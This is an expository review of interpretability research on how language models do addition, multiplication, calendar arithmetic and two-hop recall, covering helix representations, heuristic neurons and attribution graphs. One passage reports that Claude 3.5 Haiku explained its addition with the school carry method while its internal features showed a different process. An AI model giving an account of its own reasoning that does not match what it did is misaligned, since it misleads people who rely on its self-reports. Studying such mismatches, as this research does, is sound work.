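### Numbers as points on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. They first examined how GPT-J represents a single number. After the first layer, its activations contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, plus a component that increases almost linearly as the number goes from 0 to 99. They added 100 to this list of periods, partly because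 it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

They then described the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by nine values. One is a itself. The other eight are the coordinates of a on four circles, one for each period T:

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10, 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. For 36, the nine values are 36 on the line, (1, 0) for period 2, (0.31, 0.95) for period 5, (−0.81, −0.59) for period 10 and (−0.64, 0.77) for period 100. The same information is easier to follow as angles:

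| Part | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Period 2 (odd or even) | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Period 10 (last digit) | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Period 100 (last two digits) | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

In every row, the first two entries add up to the third, ignoring full turns of 360°. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

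The circles make up for the imprecision of the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers with an R² of 0.997. But adding positions along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and patched in the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Patching in only the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing the entire activation. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J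 uses for addition, but it's less complete for some other tasks. When the model multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16 and the nine directions raised it by 6.65.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock algorithm from modular addition. They divide GPT-J's computation into three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

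Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produced 84% of the heads' combined effect. When the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and fixed the rest at their average values, the model still answered 80% of prompts correctly. They fitted the input to each neuron they kept with a formula made of linear and cosine terms in a, b and a+b. Replacing the real inputs with the formulas' values retained about 75% of the performance.

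Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the crucial step, the computation that turns two helices into a third. They treat the helix for a+b at the last token as compelling evidence for the Clock. As in modular addition, however, the form of a result reveals little about the method behind it, since a set of memorised rules could produce results in the same form. In Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the sum's helix had a weaker effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that this model uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLP neurons can multiply two weighted sums.

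### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how individual neurons contribute to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Patching one component at a time revealed a similar structure, in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position and the MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer there. In Llama 3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

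Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. The problem 226−68 activates several such neurons. Each raises the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", which lies between a general algorithm and memorising every answer.

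They could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. This figure depends on a list of rules they drew up after inspecting the neurons, and on a fairly lenient criterion. A neuron matched a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts the rule covered exceeded 0.6.

Ablation provides stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. The researchers also predicted which neurons each prompt would need, using only its operands and answer. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they tested.

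The circuit's headline faithfulness score of 0.96 is easy to overinterpret because it is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. A circuit that ranks a wrong answer just above the right one therefore still scores close to 1. The account also explains the model's mistakes less well. Problems that Llama 3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, and the neurons' total contribution towards the right answer was only slightly smaller.

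### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. Suppose a neuron takes input from the period-10 circle and responds to sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of a Clock. Many such neurons together can single out one answer, much as McCracken and colleagues describe for modular addition. On this reading, the helix is the format that carries numbers between layers, and the heuristics are the computations that individual neurons perform on it.

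The two accounts differ on whether one formula covers every pair of numbers. Rotation works the same way for all pairs, whereas a bag of heuristics can have gaps and special cases. Neither account explains how a model first combines separate information about two numbers into information about their sum.

A neuron that adds a contribution from each number and fires when the total exceeds a threshold cannot detect the last digit of a sum in one step, so the network needs an intermediate stage. To detect sums that end in 5, for example, the neuron would have to fire for both 36+59 and 32+53. The neuron's totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 36+53 and 32+59, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. At least one total in the second pair must therefore also exceed the threshold, even though those sums end in 9 and 1.

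### Tracing one sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, pointed out this constraint and found features that could fill the gap. They work at Anthropic and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Individual neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute that is easier to read. From it they produce an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts contributed to the output for one prompt:

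1. They train a second network to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are numerous (30 million in the largest version for Haiku), but only a few are active at a time. Each reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones.
2. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features, hold the attention patterns fixed at the values from the original model, and add correction terms so that the output matches exactly.
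3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This is its activation multiplied by the connection between them. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. They discard the parts that matter least and group similar features by hand.
5. They change the activations of these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

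For 36+59, the graph shows two main paths. The approximate path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "about 92". The last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "ends in 5". Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the approximate path only has to be accurate to within about five to identify 95. The method needs no separate carry, since the approximate sum already includes it.

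The features for "6 plus 9" work like entries in a memorised addition table, and they are the intermediate stage the constraint requires. Such a feature fires for 36+59 and 26+49. It can also fire for 36+49 and 26+59 without causing an error, because those sums end in 5 too.

Interventions in the original model mostly agreed with the graph. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path largely intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 is consistent with adding 9 and 9, but reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

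They found features that match both earlier accounts. Many behave like the heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues, and the two paths resemble approximate and precise versions of the rotation method. Some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, can't be naturally described in terms of circles. This favours a mixed account, in which periodic representations account for much of the computation alongside rules that don't fit them.

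In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same approximate and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's explanation can therefore describe a correct method that the model did not use.

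They also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in contexts with no plus sign, including astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started just after 1959, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4+5 promote 9 as an answer but also contribute to the steps that lead to 27. Other features, which recognise the type of expression, help determine whether the model answers 9 or uses it as an intermediate result.

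These findings depend on how well the substitute model represents the original. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best substitute without corrections predicted the same next token only 50% of the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases. Corrections make the outputs match on one prompt at a time, but nobody can interpret them, and the substitute may still compute the answer differently. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one position to another. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture a small fraction of the computation. The two paths for 36+59 are well supported because the interventions changed the original model's output. The lack of a carrying step in the graph is weaker evidence that the model never carries.

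### Separate neurons for separate digits

If one path handles the last digit, there may be similar paths for the other digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for them in Llama 3 (8B and 70B), OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using three-digit sums. For each digit position, they selected the MLP neurons whose activations best distinguished digit pairs at that position, such as 7+1 from 4+3. They then replaced only those neurons' activations with activations from another problem. In one example, they patched the units neurons from 261+512 = 773 into 347+231 = 578. The answer changed to 573, which has the last digit of 773 and the first two digits of 578.

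| Model, addition | Units changed alone | Tens changed alone | Hundreds changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are well above chance, since the intended answer is one specific three-digit number. The Llama and OLMo results are especially informative because those models receive 347 as a single token, so the input doesn't separate its digits.

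However, the sets of neurons are very large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the three addition sets, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5%. The patch often failed, particularly in the 70B model, and the results in the table are for the best selection threshold in each case. The problems also involve no carries, so the digits of the answer are independent. Such experiments can show that a model can handle digits separately, but not how it coordinates them when one column affects the next.

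### When carries go wrong

Errors offer another way to test these accounts. When GPT-J got a two-digit sum wrong, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its answer was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. These errors do not seem to come from a problem with carrying, because answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to ten or more.

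The researchers propose instead that GPT-J makes these mistakes when it converts the sum into logits. The logits have a strong period of ten, so when the right answer is 95, 85 and 105 also score well. An approximate path that misses by more than five would produce the same errors. Either explanation fits Sutter and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1-8B hardly needed the carry directions they had identified.

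Models that write one digit per token start with the leftmost digit, so they have to work out what will carry into it before writing the digits to its right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers, where the carry can be 0, 1 or 2. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry.

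In 123+392+136, the parts to the right of the hundreds column are 23, 92 and 36. They add up to 151, so the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is then 1+3+1+1 = 6. If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, a true value of 1.51 is safe, but a value of 1.96 can easily slip over the threshold to 2. In their formula, the chance of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ)

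Here δ is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was σ ≈ 0.05, which gives these predictions:

| Sum | Carry potential at the hundreds | Carry | Predicted chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123+392+136 | 1.51 | 1 | practically 0 |
| 161+172+263 | 1.96 | 1 | 21% |
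| 171+271+161 | 2.03 | 2 | 27% |

The model's actual errors followed this pattern, occurring mostly near whole numbers and rarely halfway between them. The formula fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

This supports the idea that errors happen near thresholds, but not necessarily that the model makes a noisy continuous estimate. A model that used only the next column or two would also make more errors when the carry potential is near a whole number, because columns further to the right then decide the carry. Pairs of problems with the same carry potential could distinguish the two explanations. For example, 171+271+161 and 164+175+264 both have a carry potential of 2.03, so the noise formula predicts the same error rate for both. In the first problem, the tens column alone sums to 20, which guarantees a carry of 2.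 In the second, it sums to 19, so a model that used only that column could not determine whether the carry is 1 or 2.

Wen and colleagues also pushed last-layer activations from the average activation for one combination of digit and carry towards the average for the next, and the output digit changed. Errors near the threshold needed a smaller push to change than secure answers did. However, the two averages differ in the output digit as well as the carry, so the push might act on the digit directly.

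In their correction experiment, one probe read the sum of the current column, another read the carry potential, and a program overrode the model's digit when it conflicted with the two readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. A probe that read the correct digit directly reached 89.13%, so the gain is little evidence for the geometric account. Combining the column probe with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while combining the true column sum with the probed carry raised it to only 90.5%, so the carry is evidently less reliable than the column sum.

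*AI-rithmetic* (2026) offers a simpler statistical description, in which a model has the same, independent chance of error at each "close carry" in a problem. On problems with exactly 15 close carries, this description matched some models' mistakes, although several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry.

### The same sum in words and code

The evidence for heuristic neurons came from bare expressions such as "226−68=". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons matter when the problem appears as a word problem or as Python code. For each format, they ranked the late-layer neurons in three Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters) by how much patching them changed the answer. The three rankings overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less beyond that. This suggests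 that the formats share a core set of neurons, and that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to particular formats.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model has one circuit for all three formats, and that this circuit is sometimes in the wrong state.

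The result shows that the later layers can use these activations whatever the format. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures, because the donor problem had the same numbers and answer, and its late-layer activations may already have contained that answer. Copying them would then repair the output even if the model had originally misread the word problem and passed on the wrong numbers.

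### Multiplication: a diagnosis that led to a repair

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used interpretability to find out why training fails. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, with the last digit written first. With ordinary training, fewer than 1% of the answers were entirely correct, and a 12-layer network did no better.

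The same two-layer architecture reached 100% accuracy when trained with implicit chain-of-thought. In this method, the training examples at first include the written working, and the researchers remove a few more tokens of it each round until only the problem and answer remain. The architecture could therefore represent a solution that ordinary training did not find.

To see what the failed network lacked, consider how each digit of a product depends on the others. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the ones before them, and so on, then digit k of the answer comes from a running sum:

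running sum at k = (all products aᵢbⱼ with i+j = k) + carry from k−1

Each digit of a product can be computed from a running sum, which adds the digit products for that position to the carry from the previous position. The digit is the remainder when this sum is divided by 10, and the carry is the quotient, rounded down. For 12×34, the first running sum is 2×4 = 8. The second is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1×3 plus the carry, which is 4, so the answer is 408. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle digits of the answer depend on the most digit products and on a chain of earlier carries.

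Three measurements showed the same gap. When the researchers changed one digit of the input, the middle digits of the answer responded as they should in the successful network but not in the failed one. Linear probes recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network. During ordinary training, the network learned the two lowest digits, the highest digit and eventually the third-lowest, but never the four in between.

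They also worked out part of the method the successful network used. In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier token. In the second layer, other heads collect the information needed to compute the current digit of the answer. The successful network represented digits with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which Kantamneni and Tegmark had also found in general language models. The failed network showed no obvious pattern like this.

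Bai and colleagues then tested the diagnosis by adding a second objective to ordinary training. A linear readout from two attention heads had to predict the running sum at each digit. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without being trained on written working. Its attention patterns resembled those of the first successful network, although one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

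The repair could easily have failed, which makes it a more demanding test than most interpretability findings face. Its success confirms that the running sum is useful and that ordinary training had not led the network to compute it. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary training had failed, since giving a network the correct intermediate results may help with many kinds of learning problem. The repair also requires someone to know the right intermediate quantity in advance, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only to this task.

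*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the wider lesson, arguing that the distant connections come from writing numbers as a single line of digits, not from multiplication itself. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is compatible with the diagnosis of Bai and colleagues, whose networks received the digits in a line, but it suggests that a different layout could have removed the difficulty they trained the network to overcome.

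## Counting forward in months and weekdays

Answering "What month is six months after August?" requires addition that wraps around from December to January. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the activations at the month word in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B lie on a circle in calendar order, which seems well suited to this task. Weekdays form a similar circle. They then moved the starting day or month to another position on its circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

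If so, the model might answer by rotation. At 30° per month, August is at 240°. Adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or February. Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3.1-8B against an alternative in which the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

### Where the predictions differ

The experiment by Engels and colleagues can't show whether the model rotates or adds, because it has to identify the starting month either way. The two methods differ after that step, because a model that rotates never needs to represent the number 14, which is the same point as 2 on a circle of twelve months.

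| | Rotating the month circle | Adding, then converting |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that pass December | No harder than others | Need an extra step |
| Sums of 3 and 15, which both give March | Same position | Different positions |
| Activations from "6+8=" | No reason to work in a month question | Should produce February |
| Periods of the circles that carry the result | 12 for months, 7 for weekdays | The same as for ordinary numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10 |

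Feucht and colleagues first compared accuracy on questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They used offsets of up to two full cycles and counted January and Monday as 1.

| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Larger sum | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary addition | – | – | 97.2% |

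A model that only rotated a circle would have no particular trouble passing December, because a circle has no start or end. The wording of the question matters a great deal. When Engels and colleagues introduced the problem with "Let's do some calendar math", Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and 78 of the 144 pass December. They used a slightly different model and compared only the scores of valid answers, but their result shows that passing December need not cause errors, so accuracy is weak evidence for addition.

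### Finding the layer that combines the inputs

Feucht and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last token of the prompt to find where the model combines the month and the offset. They searched separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer. For example, patching only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

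The month and the offset were both present at the last token just before the MLP of layer 18. Patching the month there produced the predicted answer in 93.4% of cases, and patching the offset did so in 97.5%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, while patching the answer now worked in 85.2% of cases. The same change occurred at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, although DAS separated the two inputs less well in ordinary addition (62% and 64%).

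If the model rotated the month circle, that circle should be present at this point. Probes detected it at the month word throughout the network, but did not reliably detect it at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This suggests that the model does not rotate the circle, but the probes covered only the five directions along which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a fainter circle.

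### Swapping sums and calendar questions

The patching experiments give stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6+8=" into a month question at layer 18, using the DAS directions for both tasks together. The model tended to answer "February" and did not answer "14". For months, these patches succeeded about as often as the unmodified model answers correctly, and for weekdays and hours, at least 40% of the time. DAS can create connections that a model does not normally use, but the researchers trained it on each task separately, so it had no opportunity to learn the conversion between tasks.

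They also patched in the opposite direction. Copying an activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should make the model answer 14 (8 + 6). The model gave the predicted sum, or a number exactly 100 higher, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers even though both lead to September, so the activation must have held more than a position on the month circle. The patch probably did not carry the month and the offset separately, because by that point patching the month alone hardly worked.

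A plausible explanation for the answers that are 100 too high is that 14 and 114, like 95 and 195 in the previous section, have identical positions on the number circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are always small. So the activation may not distinguish 14 from 114 when it enters an addition prompt.

Weekdays are harder to explain. Patching from "two days after Tuesday" into an addition prompt tends to give 8 instead of 4, as if Monday were number 5. In a later experiment, numbering Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2 gave the best results. The two numberings are compatible if the model treats the numbers 0 to 6 in that experiment as 10 to 16, since counting up from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10 and the next Monday 12. This is possible because the experiment changed only circles that determine the last digit.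 Nobody has explained why Monday would be 5.

### Tracing 6 + 8 through the circles

If the model answers calendar questions by adding ordinary numbers, it should represent the result on the circles that language models use for numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read these circles from prompts of the form "a+b=". For each period T, one probe predicted cos(2π(a+b)/T) and another sin(2π(a+b)/T). The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes again showed circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 when applied to calendar questions at layer 18.

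Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the company where much of this research took place, traces "six months after August" through the three shortest periods. Each circle adds its own two angles:

| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum | Possible sums from 2 to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
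| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34 |

The two circles with shorter periods are redundant in principle, given the one with period 10, but they help to separate neighbouring numbers, as in modular addition. For example, 14 and 15 are only 36° apart on the circle with period 10 but opposite each other on the one with period 2.

These three circles are not enough to answer the question. The remaining candidates, 4, 14, 24 and 34, stand for April, February, December and October. A circle with period 20 would rule out 4 and 24, and one with period 50 would then rule out 34. The account therefore depends on longer periods, for which the evidence is weaker.

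To test whether the model uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues moved the activation to a new position on each one. If r is its original distance from the centre of a circle and n′ is the sum they want the model to use, the new position is

(α · r · cos(2πn′/T), α · r · sin(2πn′/T))

For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting n′ to 6 should change the answer to June. On average, this kind of steering shifted probability to the intended answer in all four tasks, even though the probes were never trained on calendar questions. This is good evidence that the tasks share a representation of the sum.

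However, Feucht and colleagues used a very strong intervention, setting α to 10, which puts the activation ten times as far from the centre as normal. Even then, steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". They think other information in the model may compete with the circles. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

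### The 28 addition neurons

To find the MLP neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output pattern d lies along the DAS directions for the answer:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A value of 1 means that the neuron writes only along those directions. For ordinary addition, 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. At the same threshold they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

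| Task, offsets within one cycle | Unmodified | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in layer 18 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The last column also serves as a control. Removing more than 99% of the layer's neurons did far less damage than removing these 28, so the damage isn't just from disturbing the layer. Both experiments left the rest of the model intact, so the 28 neurons account for most of what this one MLP contributes. Other parts of the model must contribute to the calculation too, because without these neurons it still answered calendar questions correctly far more often than chance.

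Unlike the simple threshold neurons in the previous section, each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results. In one neuron, the first weighted sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the hour plus the offset also leaves a remainder of 1. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way in the hours task. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers.

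The neurons form separate groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions of one group's neurons add up to an arrow that points towards the position of 22 on that circle. The neurons therefore act both as heuristics and as parts of a rotation, but they rotate number circles rather than the circle of months.

Consistent with this account, removing only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. For a sum of 14, probability moved from February to January and March.

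The list of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. When the researchers kept only those neurons, most of the additional errors in ordinary addition came from sums of two large numbers. They suspect their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

### What the circle of months and weekdays does

The calendar circles do matter at other stages. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied layer 28 of the same model, well after the addition. Grouped by answer, the activations there again form a circle in calendar order. When the researchers moved an activation gradually around the weekday circle, probability passed through the days in between, but when they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. This circle helps determine which answer the model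 gives, but it doesn't show how the model found that answer.

At the start of the process, the weekday circle seems to work more like a set of labels. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle at layer 2, at the position of the weekday itself. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Positions between two days did not represent a time of day either. Moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction associated with early and late times changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. They mostly used ordinary sentences rather than calculations, but their finding fits the addition account, because the model only needs to distinguish seven days to convert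 a day into a number.

A circular arrangement can therefore exist in a model, and even affect its output, without the model using it to calculate. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that such arrangements can arise from patterns in the training text. Feucht and colleagues examined only Llama 3.1-8B and only questions that count forward, so it is unknown how far the addition account applies to other models or to questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

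### Why the model gets some questions wrong

The model gives the wrong answer for "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. But when Feucht and colleagues patched activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. This is close to the success rate for month questions in general, which suggests that many errors arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum into a month. The researchers did not study how it does this.

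A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), complicates this explanation. The team tested whether they could correct the model's answers by making its number circles more regular. They extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, where the model's accuracy was 36.3%, and trained a small addition to the weights of layer 4 using only questions with sums of up to 24. The training rewarded the model for placing the starting month and the offset at their ideal positions on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 at layer 18, and never used the correct answers.

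| Method | Accuracy, sums up to 96 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% |
| Training on correct answers | 71.9% |
| Training on ideal circles | 73.3% |
| The same training in randomly chosen planes | 28.4% |
| Copying the trained model's circles into the original | 37.3% |
| Copying the 16 directions that changed most | 68.9% |

The two kinds of training work about equally well. The table gives the best version of each, and both scored 62.8% when Todd and colleagues chose the settings by performance on sums from 25 to 36. The failure in random planes shows that the choice of circles matters, which supports the original account.

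But the improved circles do not explain the improved answers, since copying them into the original model had almost no effect. Training on the circle with period 2 alone raised accuracy to 63.0%. That circle only distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, which isn't enough to identify a month, so the training must have changed something else as well. The 16 directions that changed most seem to mainly represent the sum. For each sum, the researchers averaged the trained model's activations along these directions and copied the average into the original model, which raised its accuracy to 60.5%.

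This suggests that the later layers of the original model can convert many sums correctly if they receive a cleaner version. Another result supports this. When Todd and colleagues trained a small addition to a single layer on the correct answers, it helped in the early layers but made little difference after about layer 14. This surprised them, because a fault in the conversion should be easiest to repair in the layers that perform it. Retraining all the weights in layers 16 to 31 raised accuracy to only 49.8%, while retraining those in layers 0 to 15 raised it to 62.7%.

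Both findings could be right if the original model's sum is clear enough for an addition prompt but too imprecise to convert reliably into a month. But the copying experiment can't confirm this. The sum determines the month, so the copied activations may already have contained the month.

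## Questions that need two facts

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the answer to one factual question is the subject of the next. Texas, the intermediate entity, corresponds to the sum in (2+3)×4, except that the model has to recall it instead of calculating it.

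A right answer doesn't show that a model took both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first step is to find the year, 1984, and the second is to find the host, the United States. A model could skip the year if its training text often mentioned Johansson together with the United States. It could also guess the most common answer to questions of this kind.

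### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the same purpose. They built questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" and dropped any whose starting entity linked directly to the answer in Wikidata. They also dropped questions in which the name of one entity gave away a later one, and tested each model only on questions whose individual facts it knew.

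Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out their reasoning, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly. So they can chain facts, and they mainly have difficulty when they must recall the facts from memory. Smaller models can struggle whether the facts are recalled or given in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing on a simple two-hop question about birth years stated in the prompt.

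Filters like these remove some memorised pairs but can't remove all of them, because two things can appear together in many texts without being directly linked in Wikidata. Interventions can test individual answers more directly.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas sentence. In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce Austin. Alongside this two-step route, a shortcut leads directly from Dallas to Austin.

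The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

For the main test, the researchers took the features for California from the sentence "the capital of the state containing Oakland is". They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California features in their place. The model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

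A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not have changed its answer to Sacramento. The experiment therefore shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much that route contributes when nobody intervenes. However, the answer to the donor sentence about Oakland is also Sacramento, so the "California" features taken from it might have carried part of the answer with them. A donor sentence that asked for the governor of California would not have this problem.

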